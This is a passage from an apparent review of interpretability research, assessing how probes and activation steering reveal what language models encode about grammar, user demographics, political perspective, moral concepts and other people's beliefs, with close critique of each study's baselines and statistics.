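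Li and Kim found a smaller advantage over probability. On BLiMP pairs, their probes ranged from 13.4 points worse than probabilities to 6.9 better, with the small models at the lower end. Their probe is simpler and they used only the final layer, whereas Wang and colleagues tuned both the layer and the weights. So whether a probe beats probability depends on the probe as well as the model. The agreement between the studies is more important, since they used different training sentences, kinds of error and layers.

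Together, the two studies make a good case that larger language models contain decodable information about grammaticality that is not just probability or plausibility. A useful further check would be to train a classifier only on word sequences and test its transfer to BLiMP in the same way. Neither study tested whether the models use the direction.

### Do better trees mean better grammar?

If a network uses the tree that a structural probe finds, models with clearer trees might be expected to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They proceeded in four steps:

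1. They trained the structural probe, a variant of it and a third probe that also predicts the direction of each connection, using automatically parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank. They first subtracted each word's context-free vector, to reduce the influence of word meaning.
2. They chose the best layer on Penn Treebank test sentences and applied the probes to the grammatical sentence of every BLiMP pair.
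3. They measured how often each model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical partner.
4. They fitted a straight line across the models to predict accuracy on the pairs from the probe's score.

None of the three probes predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. For the structural probe, the fitted line rose by 0.133 points of accuracy for each point of UUAS, but the slope was not significant (p = 0.12). For the probe that predicts direction, the line was flat. On subject-verb agreement, where a syntax tree should be especially useful, the slopes for all three probes were slightly negative and far from significant.

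The structural probe and its variant predicted accuracy on one of BLiMP's 13 groups of paradigms, which tests whether words such as "themselves" agree with the noun they refer to. As a check, Agarwal and colleagues built a control probe that predicts how similar two words of the same class are in GloVe, a set of context-free word vectors. This probe needs no information about sentence structure, yet it predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well as the structural probe predicted accuracy on agreement. One significant result among many tests is therefore weak evidence that syntax trees explain behaviour.

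The overall result is less decisive than the paper's title suggests. With 32 models, the structural probe's figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between tree scores and grammatical accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. This interval rules out a close relationship, but a moderate one remains possible.

#### Checking the one connection that matters

Many connections in a whole tree are irrelevant to a given contrast, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at single connections in four of BLiMP's hardest paradigms. Two of the paradigms test agreement. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", for example, the verb must agree with "prints", so the critical connection joins "prints" and "aggravate". The other two involve questions inside longer sentences, where the critical connection joins a word such as "what" to the verb that takes it as an object.

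For each sentence, the researchers recorded whether the structural probe found the critical connection and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four paradigms, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

The match rate depends partly on how often each test succeeds, so a rate near 50% does not by itself show that the two are unrelated. If the probe finds the connection in 80% of sentences and the model gets the verb right in 50%, two unrelated tests would match half the time. If the model got the verb right in 90%, they would match 74% of the time by chance. Comparing the model's accuracy when the probe succeeds with its accuracy when the probe fails would avoid this problem. The low match rates do still rule out the idea that the model gets the verb right exactly when the probe finds its subject.

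Finally, Agarwal and colleagues compared, for each model and paradigm, the UUAS of sentences from pairs the model got right with that of sentences from pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 paradigms had at least five of the 32 models with significantly better trees for the pairs they got right. The researchers describe the scores in the other paradigms, over 85% of the total, as largely overlapping. That is reasonable, although a non-significant difference can also mean that a model made too few mistakes in a paradigm to allow a good comparison.

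### Two explanations for the mismatch

One explanation is that the probes miss grammatical knowledge that the models use. The models solve most BLiMP pairs, so they must have some way of choosing the right form. The probes often connect a verb to the noun next to it, a mistake that the models often avoid. A probe's score is a poor measure of the model's knowledge if the model encodes grammar non-linearly, or if the probe learned to favour nearby words because most connections in its training data are short. If this explanation is right, a better probe should predict the model's behaviour.

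The other explanation is that the two tests measure different things. UUAS gives the connection between "every" and "vase" the same weight as the one between "prints" and "aggravate". A minimal pair depends on a single contrast, and a model's preference can also reflect how common the two word forms are. To get agreement right, a model only has to carry the number of the right noun to the verb, which does not require a tree. The interventions on BERT showed that it did this partly through other words in the sentence. Li and Kim's results also fit this explanation. Probes did better than probabilities on some BLiMP paradigms and worse on others, and the pattern was similar in nearly all their models. Information about grammar in the activations may not always reach the output.

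The second explanation easily accounts for the weak results with whole trees. It is less convincing for the critical connections, where the probe's known bias towards nearby words probably matters more. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests such as BLiMP remain the best measure of a model's grammatical knowledge. Such tests are certainly better than probes for predicting which mistakes a model will make, but they cannot show how it avoids mistakes.

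An intervention could distinguish between the explanations. If a model relies on the tree that the probe finds, moving a verb's vector closer to the wrong noun in the probe's space should make the wrong verb form more likely. Agarwal and colleagues report that Tucker, Qian and Levy made similar changes in 2021. Some changed the output as predicted, but the results were inconsistent across models and probes. The evidence that models use whole trees is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they use grammatical number.

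### Deriving a probe from a theory of the code

An ordinary probe shows that a property can be decoded, but not how the network encodes it. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) derive their probe from a theory of how networks encode information. In their account, a representation binds fillers to roles. In "the actor will see the chef", the fillers "actor", "see" and "chef" have the roles of subject, verb and object.

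Simply adding the words' vectors would lose the difference between "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". Zhang and McCoy instead multiply each filler vector f by its role vector r, which gives a table of products, and add up the tables:

T = Σ f_i r_i′

Here r_i′ is the role vector written as a row. Suppose "actor" is (3, 1) and "chef" is (1, 2), while the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Without its verb, the first sentence gives a table whose first column is (3, 1) and whose second is (1, 2). Swapping the nouns swaps the columns. Multiplying the table by a vector u recovers the subject if the dot product of u is 1 with the subject role and 0 with every other role. In this example u is (1, 0), and the result is (3, 1), the vector for "actor".

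Zhang and McCoy assume that a network's activations are a linear transformation of such a table:

h = W vec(T) + b

where "vec" writes the table as one long list. They generated sentences with 77 occupations as possible subjects and objects and five verbs, and adjusted the fillers, roles, W and b to reproduce the activations of six models. For three language models, including Qwen3-8B, they used the vector at the full stop. The formula explained over 60% of the variation in the activations of each language model and over 90% for each of three models designed to produce sentence vectors.

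The formula yields a probe without separate training. The probe approximately reverses W, applies u to extract the filler for one role, and compares the result with the vector for each known word. These steps are all linear, so they combine into an ordinary linear probe. The constructed probes for subject, verb and object were about as accurate as trained ones. They share one set of filler vectors, which suggests that the models encode "actor" in a related way whether the actor sees or is seen. Separately trained probes would not reveal this connection.

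The same formula predicts the effect of an intervention. The prompt "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" should continue with "actor". Activation patching can change the answer to "linguist" by copying in activations from a second prompt that has "linguist" in place of "actor". Zhang and McCoy computed the required change from the filler and role vectors instead of running the second prompt, and got almost identical effects at every layer and position they tested. In OLMo-2-13B, the two methods' effects correlated at 0.9998. This is stronger evidence than probe accuracy, because changes computed from the formula altered the model's output as predicted.

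However, the probed sentences are very simple. The subject is always the second word and the object is always the last, so a code for position would work as well as a code for grammatical role. Testing sentences with relative clauses or a different word order could distinguish the two. Zhang and McCoy also supplied the roles themselves and leave full sentence trees to future work.

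## Social information: what probing has established

Probes can predict something about a writer's gender, age or background from many networks' activations, but no result on social information is as well supported as the result on subject-verb agreement. The highest scores come from conversations that language models wrote to reveal the attribute, and classifiers that only count words do about as well on those conversations. Scores on conversations with real people are much lower. The best evidence that a model uses such information comes from an experiment in which researchers shifted a chatbot's activations in a chosen direction and its advice changed to match.

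### Where the labels come from

Social labels, unlike grammatical ones, have to come from outside the text or from text written to match a chosen label, and every source has its own errors.

*SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) used reviews from the website Trustpilot, where users had stated their own age and gender. It labelled reviewers under 35 "young" and those over 45 "old", and left out everyone in between because labels near a boundary are unreliable. Leaving them out also makes the task easier than predicting the age of an arbitrary writer. All the *SocioProbe* datasets recorded gender as either "man" or "woman".

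Other labels are guesses. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used tweets for which an earlier algorithm had estimated the author's race from their location and the words in the tweet. A probe that predicts this label from text is partly predicting the output of another text classifier. Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge that the wording of the tweets is unusually informative about this label. Their age and gender labels came from annotators who had looked up 436 Twitter users on LinkedIn and judged gender by name and photograph.

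In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found no suitable conversations with labelled users, so they generated conversations with language models playing the users. They dropped the category "non-binary" because the generated conversations mixed up gender identity and sexual orientation.

The classes are also badly unbalanced. Men wrote 79% of the Reddit posts in the *SocioProbe* data. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations in which few participants were Black, Muslim, widowed or non-binary, so a probe could be fairly accurate without ever predicting those labels.

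The hardest problem is that different groups write about different things. In one of Neplenbroek and colleagues' datasets, younger users talked more about job searches, older users about elections, women about recipes and travel, and men about AI. A probe can therefore predict age and gender better than chance by recognising the topic. A researcher studying grammar can change only the subject's number and keep the neighbouring words the same, but can't isolate age in this way, because the wording is usually the network's only evidence of it. The question is whether the network combines the clues in the wording into something more general.

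### Traces in networks trained for other purposes

Lauscher and colleagues probed RoBERTa and the related DeBERTa models. They averaged the last layer's vectors over each text and trained a small non-linear probe on Trustpilot reviews and on posts from Facebook, Reddit and the fitness site Fitocracy. With RoBERTa-large, the F1 for gender was 80.7% on Facebook posts by public figures and 57.3% on posts by members of Congress. They suggest that gender is less evident in formal writing.

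The higher figure is hard to judge without a baseline. Women wrote two thirds of the public figures' posts, so always answering "woman" would give an F1 of 80% for that class but a macro F1 of only 40%. Congress has 535 voting members, so a sample of 20,000 posts contains about 37 per member. A random split would put most members in both the training and test sets, and the probe could have raised its score by recognising them, but it evidently gained little, given the low figure for Congress.

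Lauscher and colleagues also compared models trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words. Scores for judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable rose quickly with more training text, whereas scores for gender and age rose slowly and were still rising at 30 billion words. Averaged over the datasets, each tenfold increase up to 1 billion words added between 0.3 and 2.6 points, and the final increase to 30 billion added 8.6. They conclude that models need a great deal of text to learn about social groups. However, the final increase also changed the kind of text. The smaller models were trained on Wikipedia and self-published books, while the 30-billion-word model, the original RoBERTa, was also trained on news and web pages, which are closer to the reviews and posts in the datasets.

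Information about gender and age was also harder to locate than information about grammar. Later layers usually gave better scores, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and in one DeBERTa model earlier layers often did better. Measuring description length instead of F1 gave similar comparisons between models. Neither measure shows how much a classifier could predict from word counts alone, so these results establish little beyond the fact that the information can be decoded.

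#### Removing the traces

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether a network retains social information that does not help with its task. They trained LSTMs on tweets to predict either the sentiment of emojis removed from the text or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that the writer's race, gender and age did not help with either task. A probe with one hidden layer could still predict all three from the LSTM's final state.

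They then tried to remove the information during training. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the author's race, gender or age from the LSTM's output, while the LSTM learns to minimise

L_task − λ L_adversary

Here L_task is the loss on the network's own task, L_adversary is the adversary's loss, and λ sets how strongly the LSTM tries to make the adversary fail. By the end, the adversary's accuracy was around 50%, which is chance, so the removal seemed to have worked. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the LSTM and trained a new probe of the same design on the same data:

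| Network's task | Property | Classifier trained directly on the property | Probe without removal | Probe after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The new probe probably succeeds where the adversary failed because the LSTM was fixed when the probe learned, whereas training had kept adjusting the LSTM to counter the current adversary. On 166,000 tweets not used in the removal, the probe for race in the sentiment network scored 59.7%, higher than before. Larger adversaries, a larger λ and several adversaries at once all helped, but none removed all the information. A chance score from one classifier is therefore weak evidence that a property is gone, even when that classifier trained alongside the network.

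Elazar and Goldberg's experiments show that demographic information is available in text classifiers. They infer that the classifiers probably base their decisions partly on this information, but the experiments don't show that. The networks may have retained dialect even though it was useless for their task, as networks did with verb tense. The result is more worrying for data in which the attribute correlates with the task. When 80% of the tweets in one sentiment class came from one racial group and 80% of those in the other class came from the other group, relying on race would have improved the network's predictions, and the probe's accuracy for race rose from 64.5% to 73.5%.

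### Reading a user's attributes from a chatbot

Chen and colleagues wanted to show users what a chatbot's activations reveal about them. They asked GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to write 13,900 conversations between a chatbot and a user with a given attribute, and told the models to make each conversation reflect that attribute. The attributes were age (child, adolescent, adult or older adult), gender (two categories), education (three) and socioeconomic status (three).

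They trained linear probes on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat, with one probe per category at each layer. For the "reading" probes, they added the beginning of a reply to the end of the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and used the vector at its last token. A second set of probes, intended for steering, used the last token of the user's own message. The table gives the best validation accuracy across layers, next to the floor that Garg later calculated from counts of words and short character sequences:

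| Attribute | Most common answer | Word and character counts | Reading probes | Steering probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Every reading probe scores within the 95% confidence interval of the count-based classifier, and every steering probe scores slightly below it. The classifier did about as well when Garg used only the user's messages (91% to 98%), so the cues are in what the invented users write, not in the chatbot's replies.

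Some of these cues may have little to do with the attribute. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 guess the users' ages, it agreed with the intended category 88% of the time, and its errors were mostly confusions between neighbouring age groups. A simple classifier that counted words recovered the intended category 98% of the time. Unlike GPT-4, the classifier had examples to learn from, so it could learn about the generating models' habits as well as about age, including where those models drew the line between a child and an adolescent.

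Garg tested for such habits by training the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and testing it on Llama-2-Chat's. Accuracy was 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. Garg concludes that part of the cue is the generating model's style. A classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations reached 93% for age and 97% for socioeconomic status, which is good evidence for this conclusion. The evidence for gender is poor, since that classifier reached 77%, only one point higher. Accuracy for gender was low with both classifiers because Llama-2-Chat's invented users reveal their gender less clearly.

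The reading probes became more accurate in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the text of the conversation. But the reading probes use the last token of a sentence that is the same in every conversation about a given attribute. In the first layers, that token's vector contains little about the user's messages, so the network has to bring in information from earlier tokens before any probe can succeed. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if the network brought in nothing more than typical words.

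The added sentence also affects what the reading probes measure. After writing "I think the age of this user is", the model is about to name an age, so the probe may be detecting the next word. If so, the results show that Llama-2-Chat can infer a user's age when prompted, but not that it keeps track of age in an ordinary conversation. The steering probes are better evidence on this because their input contains no prompt about the user.

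These results do not rule out that the model represents its user internally, because the probes would score about the same either way. To find out, a researcher would need conversations in which the attribute matters but is harder to infer from the wording.

### What steering adds

Counting words cannot change what a chatbot does, whereas Chen and colleagues could test whether their probes' directions affected its answers. They added a multiple of the probe's direction v to the activations in layers 20 to 29:

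h ← h + 8v

They did this at the last token, repeating it until the answer was complete. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, pushing the activations towards opposite values, such as "older adult" and "adolescent". GPT-4 then judged which answer was meant for whom, where guessing would be right half the time. It was right for 117 of the 120 questions with the steering probes, and for 105 with the reading probes when the activations were moved by the same distance.

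This is good evidence that the directions have a specific effect on the output, because general damage to the network would not produce answers that fit the intended user. Some effects went beyond tone. The chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a push towards low socioeconomic status it said there were no direct flights.

It is less clear what the directions represent. In the training conversations, adolescents presumably write more casually than older adults, so the age direction may partly represent casual writing. If so, steering along it would make the chatbot's answers more casual, and GPT-4 would match them to the adolescent. Steering along a direction learned only from casual and formal text by writers of the same age would help separate the effect of age from that of casual writing.

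The model responds when someone pushes its activations along this direction, but the experiment also doesn't show that the direction shapes its answers in normal use, because a large push can have effects that never occur otherwise. A complementary test would erase the direction during ordinary conversations and check whether the advice becomes less tailored to the user.

Chen and colleagues observed some unsteered behaviour when 19 people tried the system. For one man, the display showed "female", and the chatbot suggested dresses. In several such cases, the probe was wrong about the person but matched the chatbot's behaviour. These cases are consistent with the model misrepresenting the user and acting on that representation, but the same misleading words could also have affected the probe and the answer separately.

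After six turns, the probes identified these 19 people's age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time on average. Always answering "adult, female, college" would have been more accurate, at least 82%, because all 19 had at least a college degree, at least 17 were in the "adult" age group, and 11 were women.

### Conversations with real people

Neplenbroek and colleagues probed Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B using two collections of conversations whose participants had reported their own background. One, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries. The other has 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States. Three quarters of the conversations in this second collection began with a prompt written by the organisers. The probes used the vector at the last token, and the researchers kept all of a participant's conversations in the same fold.

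In some of the later layers, the probes generally did better than guessing at random or always guessing the most common answer. But with all categories included, macro F1 was mostly below 0.3 and never much above 0.4. The researchers also trained probes on balanced pairs of groups, many chosen to be far apart, such as people aged 18 to 24 and those over 55. Even then, the best scores were only about 0.7. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict.

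A macro F1 of 0.3 suggests a weak signal. If half the users belonged to one of five groups, always guessing that group would score only 0.13. The results are still far below the scores for invented users, though the two studies also differ in their models, their categories and whether a sentence about the user preceded the probed token.

The low scores may be due more to the conversations than to the models. Somebody who asks for directions to a museum reveals little about their age or religion. Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer seven attributes from the PRISM conversations. It beat the strategy of always giving the most common answer on only two of them, gender (58.6% against 49.8%) and English proficiency (70.4% against 58.9%). The study does not report results for a classifier trained on word counts, which would better show how much the text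 reveals and whether the probes found anything beyond that.

#### Topic and advice

The same study tested whether a user's background affects the advice a model gives. The researchers added questions about salaries, government benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each conversation, with 50 questions per subject. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest recommendations averaged $360. Recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

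A regression with dozens of features of the conversation explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations on the second collection. Topics were the strongest predictors. Users who had talked about luxury travel got higher recommendations, and those who had talked about looking for a job got lower ones. Comparing pairs of PRISM users shows the size of the effect for Gemma:

| Average difference in recommended salary | Same demographic group | Different groups |
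|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

A difference in topic adds about $180 to the gap between two users' recommendations, while a difference in group adds between $3 and $14. Because groups prefer different topics, topic can also indicate group. Younger users, for instance, ask more about job searches, which helps explain why their recommendations are slightly lower. But including topic in the regressions reduced the estimated influence of demographic features by only about 14% on average, so topic accounts for only part of the small association between background and advice.

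These results are compatible with the steering experiment, because shifting a chatbot's activations far along a direction can change its advice even if the value along that direction hardly varies between ordinary users or is too uncertain to matter much. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not intervene on activations, so they cannot rule out that the models use some inferred demographics, but their evidence suggests that such inference explains little of the variation in advice.

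### Political perspective

The political studies mostly concern the perspective a model adopts, not the outlook of an unknown user. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked how models produce both liberal and conservative viewpoints in American politics. They probed the attention heads of three open models, including Llama-2-7b-chat. Each layer of a transformer has many such heads, which work in parallel. They report that the activations represent political perspective linearly, with similar perspectives closer together. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* that these linear directions predict both lawmakers' voting records and the slant of news media.

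Success on both politicians and newspapers is useful evidence, because memorised facts about individual politicians would help little with newspapers. The main alternative explanation is that the probe detects only party. Researchers usually measure lawmakers' positions with DW-NOMINATE, a score based on their votes in Congress, and the two American parties barely overlap on it. Suppose the parties are the same size, Democrats average −0.4 and Republicans 0.5, and the standard deviation within each party is 0.15. Knowing only the party then gives an R² of 0.90, so a probe could score very well without distinguishing a moderate Republican from a radical one. Correlations within each party are a more informative test of whether the model represents a scale or only two groups.

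Nourji (2026) extended this kind of probing to the European Parliament, where the many political groups make it less effective for a probe to simply separate two camps. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues use several political dimensions because a single axis can confuse different concepts. For example, someone may favour both high taxes and strict limits on immigration. If a left–right probe is trained on politicians who combine opinions in the usual way, we can't tell which opinion it detects.

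According to Zhang in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, it is still unclear whether models also use these directions in their decisions. Zhang steers a model along directions that predict DW-NOMINATE scores and measures the effects on three political tasks, including detecting political bias. This is a stricter test than asking a steered model for more political text, because a direction that affects only the style of that text should have little effect on how the model judges bias.

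### Moral concepts

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six linear probes, one for each moral concern in moral foundations theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 moral sentences for each concern, each with a neutral partner of similar length, structure and topic. The main model probed was OLMo-2 1B, and the probes used vectors averaged over each sentence.

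All six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, but each was tested on only 16 sentences. A perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%, and choosing the best of 16 layers makes a perfect score by chance more likely. The probes also had 2,049 adjustable numbers but only 64 training sentences. Still, training the model clearly made a difference, since accuracy rose from chance (51%) before training to 97% after the first 5,000 steps.

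The probes were already highly accurate at the first layer, which suggests that they rely largely on individual words. The comparison with the untrained model does not rule this out, because only the trained model gives related words such as "cruel" and "brutal" similar vectors. An automated scan for keywords probably removed the most obvious telltale words, but a text classifier with pre-trained word vectors would better test whether the probes rely on individual words.

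Reblitz-Richardson relies more on the cosine between the probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, while six probes built in the same way for other properties, such as tense, topic and sentiment, averaged 0.013. The moral directions therefore share something, though they are far from identical. The shared part could be emotion, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are emotional as well as moral. Reblitz-Richardson notes that a control test with emotional but non-moral sentences is missing.

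The choice of neutral sentences also affects the cosine. When the non-moral probes all used the same neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, higher than that of the moral probes, which each had their own neutral partners. Anyone comparing directions between studies would need to know whether the probes shared neutral examples.

It is also uncertain how well the model separates one moral concern from another, because each probe only had to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, not care from fairness. Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The probe directions did not show this pattern, but the test could not have produced a significant result, because six items can form two groups of three in only ten ways, making the lowest possible p-value 0.10.

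### Other people's beliefs

Suppose Lena puts the milk in the fridge and leaves, and somebody then moves it to the table. A reader knows the milk is on the table, but Lena still believes it is in the fridge. To understand the story, the reader has to keep her belief separate from the facts, an ability psychologists call theory of mind.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports linear probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B. The probes predicted whether a belief was true from the point of view of an all-knowing observer, called the oracle, and from that of the story's protagonist. Probes on many heads were accurate for the oracle. For the protagonist, most did no better than the baseline, but on some heads a probe could recover both beliefs, in all four combinations. The combinations matter because a probe that detected only the facts would still be right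 about the protagonist whenever the protagonist was right.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied the same approach to models that process images or video as well as text. In LLaVA-Next-Video, many heads predicted the protagonist's belief accurately, so the result is not limited to one model or to written stories.

Mistral-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so the best one could score well by luck, as could the best of many layers or units. Luck is a much less plausible explanation when many heads score well, or when the chosen head scores well on examples that weren't used to choose it.

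A more serious concern is that a probe may rely on a simple cue. In stories built from a template, one sentence may state whether the protagonist saw the change, and a probe can combine that sentence with the object's location to get the right answer without any general representation of belief. To test this, researchers could change how Lena finds out, for example by having a neighbour phone her about the milk, and check whether a probe trained on the original stories still gives the right answer.
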